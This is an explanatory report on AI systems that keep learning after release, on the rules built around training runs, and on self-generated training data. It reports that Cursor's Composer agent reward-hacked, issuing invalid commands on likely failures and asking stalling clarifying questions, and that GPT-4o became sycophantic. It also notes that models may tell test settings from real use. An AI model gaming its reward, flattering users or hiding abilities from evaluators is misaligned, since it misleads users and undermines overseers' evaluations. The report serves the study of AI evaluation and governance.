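# AI systems that keep improving after release, and rules written around training runs

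## What changes when an AI system keeps learning after release?

Continual learning is learning that continues after an AI system goes into use, so that past use changes its later behaviour. Most of today's AI products do little of it. A developer finishes training a model, tests it and releases it, and the model then stays the same until the developer replaces it with a newer one. Many laws and company policies on AI rely on this pattern. They apply when a developer trains a model with more than a set amount of computing power, or when it puts a new model on the market. Such rules are hard to apply to a system that gets slightly better every week, whether through use or through many small adjustments.

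### Training, freezing and testing

The models behind chatbots are neural networks, which are layers of simple, connected processing units. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight, and the weights determine what the model puts out. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers set them. In the first stage, pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the output is wrong so that the model does better. For a leading model, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A bounded period of such computation is a training run. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Developers also save copies of the weights during training,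 called checkpoints.

After pre-training, developers refine the model in a second stage. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually with far less compute than pre-training. A hospital supplier, for example, might fine-tune a general model on a large collection of X-ray images. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an answer and receives a positive or negative score, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The score may reflect human preferences or an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025, improvements have come increasingly from refinement after pre-training and from extra computation at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger pre-training runs.

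Customers seldom use a model on its own. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other components. The software around a model, including its prompts, tools, memory and control code, is called its scaffold. A system can therefore change while the weights of the model inside it stay the same.

Current language models are usually trained, frozen, evaluated and then deployed, according to *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), an Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative post by the researcher Fazl Barez. Freezing means that training ends and the weights stop changing, so the millions of questions people then ask the model don't alter them. Updates happen separately, when the developer collects feedback and then fine-tunes, tests and releases a new version. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear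 Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026), a technical account of how such models work, puts the interval between these updates at weeks to months.

A safety test depends on the model staying the same after it is tested. Suppose a government institute tests a developer's model for dangerous abilities and writes a report. The report is useful to the public because people use the same model that the institute tested. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, a May 2026 preprint by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, formalizes this by describing a system in terms of an internal state, z, which can include its weights, its stored memories and the earlier part of a conversation. The system's answer to an input x is a random draw from a probability distribution, p(· | z, x). In a frozen system, z keeps its starting value, so the distribution depends only on x, and a tester samples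 from the same distribution as every later user. In a system that learns, z changes, so the same question can produce a different distribution of answers in June than it did in May.

Freezing a model ensures that the version tested is the version later used, but the test can still be inaccurate. Bengio and colleagues note that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use, so a dangerous ability may go undetected even if the model never changes after the test.

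Barez's post uses an invented coding assistant, CodeBot, to show what happens without that assurance. Before release, CodeBot refuses to write malware and gives only limited help with known software vulnerabilities, so it passes its tests. Its weights then update each time a user accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion. Some of those users are security researchers doing legitimate work, and over six months CodeBot becomes better at attacking software, though nobody planned it. Other users, many with good reasons, push back when it refuses a request, and because the updates favour satisfied users, it refuses less often. After six months, the test report no longer accurately describes the model.

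This is a thought experiment. According to the post, as of January 2026 continual learning at scale had not reached frontier models (the most capable ones) and was still fairly far off. The nearest real evidence comes from deliberate training. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a case in which developers rewarded a "Nerdy" conversational style and the model mentioned goblins more often, and work in which fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad behaviour made models misbehave much more broadly. Both cases show that training aimed at one trait can change another, but not how often that would happen in a system that learns from ordinary customers.

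### Three levels of learning after release

Pacchiardi and colleagues sort continual learning by where the system stores what it has learned. At the first level, in-context learning, the change lasts for one session. If a user asks a chatbot at the start of a conversation to use British spelling, it does so until the conversation ends. The model's weights do not change. The request stays in the context window, the text that the model processes each time it answers, and a new conversation starts with an empty window.

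Storage-based learning, the second level, adds an outside store that the system can write to and read from later. A familiar example is chatbot memory. If a user mentions in March that she is vegetarian, the chatbot can leave meat out of a dinner plan in April. *Teaching AI to learn*, an explanatory article from Transformer, describes memory in Anthropic's Claude as a separate database that the model can consult much like an attached file. This level also includes notes that an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little supervision) leaves for later sessions, and collections of documents that a system searches before it answers. What the system learns this way lasts across sessions, but its weights stay fixed.

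At the third level, parameter-based learning, experience after release changes the model's weights. CodeBot learns this way. When a programmer corrects the same mistake for a week, the weights shift and the assistant stops making it. That change also lasts across sessions, but no one can open a file and read it. The preprint also includes changes to how the models inside a system connect with one another at this level.

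The levels also differ in who receives the improvement. In-context learning naturally stays with one user. With the other two, a developer can keep a separate memory or set of weights for each customer, or pool what the system learns and update one version for everybody. If the learning is pooled, a single bad update reaches all users at once. If the copies are separate, they become less alike over time, so testing one copy reveals less and less about the others.

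Researchers disagree about whether all of this counts as continual learning. In his January post, Barez wrote that chat memory and document search do not, because they leave the weights unchanged, but the May preprint he co-wrote counts both. The narrower definition reflects a real difference, since a developer can delete a harmful document from a store, but nobody has a reliable way to remove a single harmful pattern from a set of weights. The wider definition is useful for asking whether a released system still behaves as it did when evaluators tested it, because stored notes can also change its behaviour.

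In another respect, the preprint's scope is narrower than a rule-maker would want. It excludes one-off fine-tuning started by a user and new versions from the provider, on the ground that neither involves continuous and autonomous adaptation to experience. That is reasonable for a study of how systems evolve on their own, but it could leave out a service like that of the start-up Trajectory. According to the business outlet Inc. Russia, a Trajectory customer takes an open-source model, connects it to the software its staff use and collects data on how well the model does. The platform then retrains the model on that data. The founders stress that people keep control of the process, so a strict reader might call each round just a fine-tune.

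Bengio and colleagues observe that continual fine-tuning after deployment lets capabilities accumulate over successive rounds of training, without a repeat of the full pre-training process. If a rule applies to each round separately, a system could go through fifty rounds that are each too small to trigger it. The same problem would arise with a system whose weights change after every conversation. For the purpose of writing rules, repeated small fine-tunes therefore belong with continual learning, even if people who study the mechanism have good reason to keep them apart.

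### Catastrophic forgetting

Customers would gain a good deal from a model that learned while in use. The main technical reason most models do not is catastrophic forgetting, which Behrouz and Mirrokni (2025), in *Introducing Nested Learning*, define as the loss of proficiency on old tasks when a model learns new ones. This happens because many skills depend on overlapping sets of weights. Training on new material changes those weights to reduce error on that material, and nothing in the standard procedure protects the old skills. According to *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning*, the psychologists McCloskey and Cohen identified the effect in 1989. Researchers treat it as one half of a dilemma between stability and plasticity, because fixing the weights in place would prevent forgetting but also prevent learning.

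Continued training can disrupt a model's existing skills in odd ways. *TFGN* (2026), a paper on continued pre-training, describes a model responding to ordinary prose with Chinese characters after a phase of training on Chinese, and to mathematics prompts with fragments of JavaScript after a phase on JavaScript. Continued learning can also erode a model's refusal of harmful requests because, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative post points out, that behavior is stored in the same weights as everything else.

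Developers have partial remedies. They can mix old training data in with the new, which researchers call replay. They can also freeze the original weights and train a small set of additional ones, which is called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. According to Transformer's article, LoRA works for small updates but cannot handle larger changes of skill.

*A Deafening Silence* (Han, Song and Park, 2026) examined forgetting when the original training data is no longer available for replay. It found the forgetting concentrated in the weights that represent words and word fragments on the model's output side, mainly those for items that rarely appear in the new data. The tests covered models of 160 million to 12 billion parameters (roughly, weights). In the seven of eight configurations that were stable, a small change to the training algorithm removed between 39.4% and 67.9% of the forgetting, leaving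 between a third and three-fifths in place. Attempts to repair the affected weights after training recovered less than 5%.

Opinions differ on how long the obstacle will last. Transformer quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicting that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. In June 2026, *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and Mirrokni) still described existing models as unable to learn continually and transfer what they learn in context into their long-term weights. The paper proposed a periodic offline phase in which a model would do this. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* notes that Google's account of the method does not mention deployment, and that the experiments used open models of 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. The method has shown promise on small models, but no public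 result yet supports the 2026 prediction.

Developers also freeze models because, as Transformer's article notes, ill-intentioned users could easily teach a model to be racist if every piece of user feedback changed its weights. This risk and the problem of forgetting are why frozen weights remain the norm. *TFGN* states that every frontier language model in use is frozen at its last training checkpoint, though it adds that the leading companies keep updating their flagship models on roughly a trillion tokens (word fragments) of new text at a time. Outsiders can't easily check either statement because companies disclose little about how often they change a model already on sale.

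### What sets a rule in motion

A rule that creates a duty to test a model or report on it must specify the event that starts the duty, called the trigger. For a frozen model, the trigger could be the end of the training run or the product launch. A system that improves gradually may have no such event. After a million conversations, CodeBot differs from the version that passed its tests, and after ten million it differs more, but each day's change is small, the name on the website is the same, and no engineer has ordered a new training run. The duty may therefore never begin, even if the rule's writer meant it to cover a system as capable as CodeBot has become.

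Like the law, many of the technical methods that developers use to evaluate models and shape their behaviour assume a fixed object. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a keynote at a research conference, points out that these methods presuppose a single static base model. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose that evaluators study how a system's behaviour changes over time, but this doesn't settle when the law should require such evaluations.

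Rules can use four kinds of trigger to start a duty. A compute trigger applies once the operations spent on training a model pass a set number. A release or modification trigger applies when a developer puts a model into use or changes one already in use. A date trigger applies on set dates, such as for a yearly review. A test-result trigger applies when a system reaches a set score, or shows a particular ability, in an evaluation. How each one treats slow improvement depends on its wording: which computation counts towards the total, how large a change counts as a modification, how far apart the dates are, and who has to run the test.

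## How are the weights of a deployed model changed in small steps?

The nearest commercial equivalent of CodeBot is Cursor Tab, a feature of the code editor Cursor that predicts a programmer's next edit whenever they type a character or move the cursor. If the model is confident enough in its prediction, the editor shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing Tab. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, reports more than 400 million requests a day and explains how Cursor retrains the model throughout the day on users' responses to its suggestions. This is online reinforcement learning, in which a developer repeatedly updates a model's weights on fresh data from use.

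### One training cycle

A cycle begins with users working with the current checkpoint. The editor logs each suggestion and the user's response. Acceptance is easy to record because the user presses a key, but someone has to define rejection. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version of Cursor's loop that logs a rejection when the user makes a different edit or lets ten seconds pass without accepting. A good suggestion can therefore be logged as rejected because the programmer looked away to check the documentation.

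The developer then converts the log into a reward, a number attached to each action. Suppose Cursor wants the model to show a suggestion only if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. In Jain's simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing the suggestion is

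0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

which is positive exactly when p is above 0.25. A suggestion with a 40% chance earns 0.15 on average. One with a 10% chance loses 0.15, so the model does better by showing nothing. Cursor's actual reward also takes account of the length of the suggestion and of jumps to other places in the code.

Next comes the change to the weights. Reinforcement-learning researchers call the model a policy, and Cursor uses a standard result about policies, the policy gradient theorem:

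∇J(θ) = E[ ∇ log π(a | s, θ) · R(s, a) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, s for the situation (the state of the user's code) and a for the action (a particular suggestion or none). π(a | s, θ) is the probability that a model with weights θ takes action a in situation s, and R(s, a) is the reward for doing so. J(θ) is the average reward the model earns with its present weights. The symbol ∇ denotes a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights raises a quantity fastest. E denotes an average over the situations users bring and the actions the model takes in them.

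The formula is useful because Cursor can estimate the right-hand side from its log. For each logged suggestion, the training software works out which change to the weights would make that suggestion more likely, and multiplies that change by the reward. The result makes an accepted suggestion more likely and a rejected one less likely, with the change for a rejection scaled by a third as much. The software averages these changes over a large batch and moves the weights a small step in the resulting direction. Showing nothing has a reward of zero, so it contributes no change of its own, but it becomes more likely as rejected suggestions become less likely.

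The estimate is sound only if the logged actions came from the model that the software is updating. Each step changes the weights, so the old log comes from a model that Cursor has already replaced. For the next step, the company has to release the new checkpoint to users and collect their responses again. In September 2025 each round took 1.5 to 2 hours. Release, which comes after training for a frozen model, is a step within training under this method and can recur a dozen times a day.

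Jain reports that the retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If usage was otherwise the same, the number of accepted suggestions rose by about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Most of the gain in acceptance rate seems to have come from holding back suggestions that users would have rejected, as Cursor designed the reward to encourage. Programmers benefit from fewer interruptions, but these figures are weak evidence that the model got better at writing code.

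GitHub's rival product, Copilot, had pursued the same goal without changing its model. According to a 2022 analysis by Parth Thakkar that Jain cites, a small separate filter scored each suggestion on 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot then hid any suggestion that scored below 15%. A user might not notice the difference, but only Cursor's approach changes the weights.

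### From code completion to a coding agent

In March 2026 Cursor extended the method to Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's instructions. Developers mostly train such agents in simulated coding environments. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a computer is fairly easy to simulate but the person directing the agent is not, and that training on real sessions removes the need to simulate that person.

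Each cycle collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current checkpoint and distils them into rewards. The training software then adjusts all of the model's weights. Before release, Cursor runs the new checkpoint through a set of tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to check that nothing has become significantly worse. The whole process takes about five hours, so the company can release several checkpoints a day. It would release more than 1,700 a year at that pace, but Cursor gives five hours as its fastest interval, not a fixed schedule.

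Cursor measured modest gains in an A/B test on Composer 1.5, in which some users got the new version and others kept the old one. The agent's edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and response times fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues don't state how many cycles produced these gains, so outsiders can't tell how much a single checkpoint adds or whether the improvement was slowing down. They also don't report how much computation a cycle uses, which someone would need to know to apply a compute threshold.

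Cursor also still releases named versions. It describes Composer 2.5 as a substantial improvement on Composer 2, though both start from the same open model, Kimi K2.5, made by the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor credits the improvement to larger-scale training, more complex simulated environments and new learning methods. On this evidence, live updates make small improvements to a product between larger rounds of training, which still account for most of the progress.

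Composer also learned to reward hack, which means scoring well in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. At first, Cursor discarded any example in which Composer issued an invalid command to one of its tools. Composer then began to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not bring a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

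The other case was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the edits the agent made, so an agent that made no edit could not lose points for a bad one. Composer began to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Sometimes a question is the right response, so no single question looked wrong. But the share of responses that contained an edit fell sharply. Cursor's staff noticed the fall while monitoring the system and changed the reward.

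Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, while people trying to finish a job will complain. This is plausible for code, which either runs or fails. But the argument assumes that users dislike the way the model cheats, and a year earlier OpenAI's users had liked it.

### GPT-4o, one name for many models

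OpenAI introduced GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to it over the following year, all under the same name. Each involved a new round of refinement after pre-training. Engineers often tested many small adjustments separately, then combined them into one updated model. This process is much slower than Cursor's, with weeks or months between versions. The main entries in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* are as follows.

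| Date | Change announced |
|---|---|
| 12 August 2024 | An update that users tended to prefer, with no specific changes listed |
| 3 September 2024 | Better use of uploaded files and of memory |
| 20 November 2024 | More natural and relevant writing |
| 29 January 2025 | Training data extended from November 2023 to June 2024; better at mathematics, science and images |
| 27 March 2025 | Better at coding and at following instructions |
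| 25 April 2025 | Better at technical problems; more proactive in conversation |
| 29 April 2025 | Reversal of the 25 April update |

OpenAI described the five major updates as focused on personality and helpfulness, but its notes also list changes in ability. The January version had seven more months of knowledge and scored higher on academic benchmarks in mathematics and science. In the August 2024 entry, OpenAI said it could not tell users exactly how the new responses differed, because measuring such changes was still a research problem.

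Developers could get the current ChatGPT version through an alias, a label that always points to the newest model. Willison (2025), who writes about AI tools for programmers, called the alias risky to build on because the model behind it tended to change without warning. He welcomed OpenAI's plan to also offer the March changes as a dated model.

The April 2025 update made GPT-4o sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone, including fresher data, better use of memory and a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one. OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*,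 a shorter post on the same episode, attributes the sycophancy to giving short-term feedback too much weight.

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the general pattern, in which models exploit quirks in the people who rate them, so that answers look better without being better. Sycophancy resembles Composer's clarifying questions in that respect, but differs in that many of the people it affects enjoy it.

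Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated evaluations of ability and behaviour, safety tests focused mainly on malicious users, and an A/B test with a small number of ordinary users. The results were good, and managers released the update because of them, even though some of the company's expert testers had reported that the model felt slightly off. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance.

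The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down responses, the same signal that had helped cause the problem. Cursor's published gains carry a similar risk, since surviving edits and dissatisfied follow-ups are the kind of user response the company trains on. When a developer tests a model on something close to the measure it was trained on, a good result may show only that the model learned what it was trained to do.

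OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had shown that something was wrong. That night, staff changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that ChatGPT gives the model) to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI had not actively announced the update because it expected the effects to be subtle. It later concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch", and promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release and to announce even minor updates.

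The rollback worked quickly because OpenAI had kept the earlier checkpoint and only one update separated it from the faulty version. In June 2025, OpenAI rolled back another model, o4-mini, less than a week after releasing a new version, because automated monitoring found that the new version was setting off more content warnings. A company that replaces its model every five hours could also keep its old checkpoints, but it would need to know how far back to go, and returning to a version from a month earlier would discard a month of useful learning along with the fault.

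OpenAI has continued to update models without renaming them. It adjusted GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026 to reduce teasing phrases at the end of answers, and GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026 to make it easier to read. In January 2026 it changed the personality of GPT-5.2 Instant by rewriting the system prompt. Outsiders cannot tell from a new tone alone whether the company has changed the weights or the system prompt.

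### Separate weights for each customer

Cursor and OpenAI each pool what they learn and give all their users the same model. LoRA is the main technique for giving customers their own weights, and developers also use it to limit forgetting.

One layer of a neural network stores its weights in a matrix, W, which is a grid of numbers. Suppose the grid has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million weights. Ordinary fine-tuning may alter all of them. LoRA instead introduces two thin matrices, B with 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A with 8 rows and 4,096 columns, and the layer computes with

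W + BA

The product BA has the same shape as W, so it can adjust any entry of W, but training changes only the 65,536 numbers in B and A, about 0.4% as many as in W. The 8 in this example is the rank, so the adapter can shift the layer's behaviour in at most eight independent directions. This helps to explain why LoRA is better suited to changing a model's house style than to teaching it the skills of a new profession.

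An adapter takes up about as much memory as a short phone video, according to Transformer. A provider can keep one copy of W and attach a different adapter for each customer. Transformer also reports that Google's Vertex AI service lets business customers adjust Gemini models with LoRA.

The cost of serving a model matters here as much as the cost of training it. AI chips are efficient when they process many requests at once against the same weights. *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, a 2026 essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, estimates that a model such as DeepSeek V3 needs more than 2,400 simultaneous streams of text to use its chips fully. Serving one person alone from a complete private set of weights might take over 100 times as much computation for the same work. If these rough figures are anywhere near right, fully personal models will stay rare for some time. Large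 companies have enough traffic to justify a complete version of their own, but smaller customers would have to make do with adapters.

Businesses already pay for this kind of service. Inc. Russia names Harvey, Rogo, Decagon, Mercor and Nvidia among the customers of the start-up Trajectory. Harvey and Rogo use it to teach models the finer points of contract analysis and company valuation. Jackson and colleagues write that Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. Customer lists show demand, but they don't measure how much the retrained models improve.

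Patel expects laboratories to eventually merge what many customers' versions have learned into the main model, but acknowledges this may be technically harder than updating one customer's weights. Merging would also raise a security problem, since a hostile user could try to plant harmful behaviour in a private copy so that it spreads to everyone.

### Weights that change during use

In the methods described so far, a developer collects data first and trains the model afterwards. In test-time training, the model trains on the text as it processes it. It makes a prediction, measures the error and adjusts some of its weights before it continues.

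Titans, a design that Google Research first published in December 2024, confines weight changes to a small memory module that runs beside a larger frozen model. According to Transformer, the module updates its own weights whenever they predict an input badly. The main model keeps its skills because its weights don't change. Whether this counts as continual learning depends on what the operator does with the module when the session ends. Saving it changes the system permanently, while resetting it makes the effect similar to that of a very long context window.

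*Nested Learning* (2025), the paper behind Behrouz and Mirrokni's approach, generalizes the idea. It treats a model's architecture and training algorithm as a set of learning problems nested inside one another, in which each component learns from its own stream of information. A standard account instead separates the fixed architecture from the training algorithm, which adjusts the weights and then stops. In the paper's view, a model learns both in training and from a conversation, at different levels of the same system.

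The practical result is a design called Hope. Search Engine Journal describes its memory as a chain of blocks that update at different rates, with fast blocks for recent information and slow ones for lasting knowledge. New material is less likely to overwrite the slow blocks. The design is meant to avoid catastrophic forgetting without freezing the whole model.

Google's later "sleep" method adds a schedule for moving information from the fast blocks to the slow ones. While the model is offline, the software adds new low-rank modules for the incoming knowledge. DonanımHaber's *Google'dan yapay zekâlarda devrim yaratabilecek yeni öğrenme yöntemi* explains that these modules give the model extra capacity, so it does not have to change its existing weights. The model learns to use the new modules to reproduce what it could previously do only with its short-term memory. It then practises on examples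 it has generated, and the software clears the short-term memory for reuse.

In one test, researchers taught models several unfamiliar languages one after another. Search Engine Journal reports that models lost the earlier languages under ordinary fine-tuning but kept them with almost no drop in performance under the sleep method. The sleep method also worked better than ordinary fine-tuning for teaching models facts from documents. These results are encouraging, but the models were small, and a planned sequence of languages is an easier test than months of mixed and sometimes hostile customer traffic.

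A preprint from November 2026 describes a model that edited its own weights without training. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and five other universities gave a 27-billion-parameter model access to its own weights, practice math problems, and a programming workspace with the training tools switched off. The model could try out an edit up to 20 times before submitting or withdrawing it. Its best edit raised accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. The model withdrew its edit in five of the eight reported sessions in that version of the experiment, and three smaller models either made no edit or broke themselves.

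Each session started again from the original weights, so the experiment does not show that such gains accumulate, and nobody appears to have replicated the result. It still matters for rule-writers because it ran on a single graphics chip in a few hours, and a rule that counts only the computation spent on training might miss all of it.

### How far deployment has got

The Georgetown law professor Wilf-Townsend wrote in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (December 2025) that no laboratory had released a general-purpose model that could update itself from everyday use as a human brain does. He knew about Cursor Tab, but it is not general-purpose because it does one narrow job.

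A year later, no laboratory has publicly confirmed such a release. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new flagship models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that month, all released as separately named versions. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November with a June knowledge cutoff, a normal gap for a model trained on a fixed body of data. Patel, writing after June 2026, still discusses continual learning as a future development.

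The best candidate for an exception is Grok 4.20, which xAI launched as a public beta in February 2026. Basenor's *Grok 4.20 Is Live*, a post on a vendor's blog, says the model has a "Rapid Learning Architecture" that improves it every week from real-world use. No known technical document from xAI supports this description. Engineers could also produce weekly improvements by fine-tuning the model by hand and releasing the result, as OpenAI did more slowly with GPT-4o.

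Wilf-Townsend's statement therefore seems to hold, but it depends heavily on the words "general-purpose" and "update itself". Composer is a large language model whose weights change several times a day in response to its users. It falls outside his description because it specializes in code and because Cursor's engineers design the rewards and the tests. GPT-4o was general-purpose, and its users' ratings shaped its weights, but OpenAI decided when to make each update. Developers have already put the separate ingredients into commercial products, but no single product combines them.

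In June 2025 Patel called the lack of continual learning a huge problem that researchers would not solve within a few years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed some months later that it was a major obstacle. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that the company had some evidence that the problem was less difficult than it seemed. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

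With a month of 2026 left, no released product has shown Douglas to be right, though a laboratory could have a solution that it has not disclosed. Amodei gave no date, so his view is hard to disprove, and the sleep results fit it slightly better than they fit Patel's. Patel's forecast has held so far for the most capable models, but it covers several more years. Transformer quotes two commentators, Nathan Lambert and Zvi Mowshowitz, who doubted that the question mattered so much. Lambert expected larger systems to produce something indistinguishable from human learning without a special method, and Mowshowitz thought that models would transform the world even if they never learned continually. Developers steadily released stronger frozen models through 2026, which supports them at least on the point that progress has not had to wait for continual learning.

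Patel also expects commercial pressure to grow once the technique works. Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 but didn't release it to the public until June. Delaying the release of a frozen model loses revenue but doesn't make the model worse. If models learned mainly from use, Anthropic would also have lost four months of training, and a rival could overtake it by releasing a weaker model sooner.

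## Can a system improve on training data it generates itself?

Cursor's method depends on users' responses, but a model can also learn from examples that it writes or selects itself. Developers have a practical reason to want this. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) cites a projection that leading models will have trained on all publicly available human-written text by 2028. Experiments show that models can gain several percentage points on standard tests this way if something reliable checks the data. Most of the gain tends to come early.

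### Attempts, checks and retraining

In the basic loop, a model makes many attempts at a set of tasks and a checker throws out the bad ones. The developer fine-tunes the model on the rest, and the updated model makes new attempts. STaR, a 2022 method, did this for reasoning by keeping only the explanations that led to a correct answer.

A model can learn from its own work when a checker adds information the model lacked, namely which attempts are right. Suppose the model solves a problem correctly in three attempts out of ten. A checker with the answer key keeps those three, and training on them makes the correct method more likely next time. Now suppose the developer has no answer key and keeps whichever answer is most common. If four of the ten attempts share the same mistake and only three are correct, the developer trains the model on the mistake, which makes it even more common in the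 next round.

Training on unfiltered output carries a further risk, model collapse. *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters* (2025) defines this as a progressive loss of quality and diversity when models train repeatedly on their own output. Rare material disappears first. If one text in a thousand mentions a disease, a sample of 500 texts has about a 61% chance of omitting it, and a model trained only on that sample then has no data about the disease. Over many rounds, the output becomes uniform and often meaningless.

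Filtering generated data can improve the result. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which a checked subset of generated data worked much better than unchecked data, and sometimes better than the full human-written set. But checkers make mistakes, and *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025), a mainly mathematical study, finds that the benefit depends on how biased and selective the checker is.

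### SEAL, a model that writes its own study notes

Zweiger and colleagues at MIT built SEAL (self-adapting language models) to test whether a model could learn to write good training data for itself. They compare the model to a student who rewrites lecture notes before an exam. The method has two nested loops.

In the inner loop, the model reads a short passage and writes notes listing its implications. If the passage says a bridge opened in 1932 after eight years of work, the notes might say construction began around 1924. The software trains a small LoRA adapter on the passage and the notes, then asks the model questions about the passage without showing it the text. The model's score on these questions measures how useful the notes were.

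The outer loop trains the model to write better notes. For each of 50 passages, the model writes five sets of notes, and the software runs the inner loop three times on each set. The software then keeps the best set for each passage, discards the temporary adapters and fine-tunes the model to write notes like the ones it kept. The team did two rounds of this with Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and then tested the model on 200 new passages. The table gives the percentage of questions it answered correctly.

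| Training material | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| Passage only | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and the model's notes, before the outer loop | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and notes written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| Passage and the model's notes, after the outer loop | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Training on the passage alone taught the model almost nothing, so the rewriting mattered. The outer loop then added 7.3 points when the model trained on one passage at a time, but only 2.8 when it trained on all 200 together, which is closer to how a developer would use the method.

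In the puzzle experiment, a 1-billion-parameter model chose its own training settings for visual puzzles from the ARC benchmark, such as whether to add rotated copies of the examples or how long to train. After the outer loop, 72.5% of its choices led to a correct solution, up from 20% before. The model solved none of the puzzles when it answered without changing its weights. But the test used eight puzzles, which the team had selected because the model could solve them with the right settings, and a configuration designed by people solved them all. The result shows that a model can learn to choose training settings, but provides little evidence about its general ability to reason.

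SEAL also left the training procedure for humans to design. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a model could in principle write any code that modifies the system, whereas SEAL's model supplies only data and settings to a fixed procedure.

Zweiger and colleagues report that returns diminished after the second round, perhaps because the model had quickly settled on breaking passages into simple facts. When they updated its weights on a series of passages, one at a time, its scores on earlier passages gradually fell. The model didn't collapse completely, and the team had added nothing to prevent forgetting.

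The method also requires a lot of computation. One round takes 750 trial fine-tunes and about six hours on two high-end chips to select 50 training examples, so a rule that counted only the final fine-tune would leave out nearly all of the computation. The outer loop needs a set of questions and answers for every passage it trains on, and in this experiment people had written them.

### Absolute Zero, a model that sets its own problems

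In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) removed the human-written problems. One model plays two roles, a proposer that invents programming tasks and a solver that attempts them. Each task consists of a program, an input and the resulting output. The solver sees part of this and must work out the rest. Given a program that reverses a list and doubles each number, and the input [1, 2], it should predict [4, 2]. In other tasks it must find an input that gives a stated output, or write a program that fits a set of examples.

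The checker is Python, an ordinary programming language. It runs each proposed program, rejects any that fail or use certain risky functions, and runs the program again to confirm that the output stays the same. Every accepted task therefore has a correct answer that nobody had to write down. Training began from a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged.

The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on r, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

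reward = 1 − r if r is between 0 and 1, and 0 if r is exactly 0 or 1

The proposer receives a reward of 0.875 for a task that the solver gets right once in eight attempts, and 0.125 for one it gets right seven times. The reward is zero if the task is impossible or always solved. As the solver improves, old tasks bring less reward and the proposer has to find harder ones. The proposer and solver share the same weights, so each update changes both.

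The version of Qwen2.5-7B specialized for code improved from 40.2 to 50.4 on a combined average of coding and mathematics tests. The best comparable model trained on human-selected problems scored 48.6. Most of the improvement was in mathematics, where the average rose from 23.9 to 39.1 even though this stage of training used only code. Some models trained on human mathematics problems averaged higher in mathematics, up to 45.8. "Zero data" refers only to this stage, since the starting model had already been trained on a large amount of human text and code.

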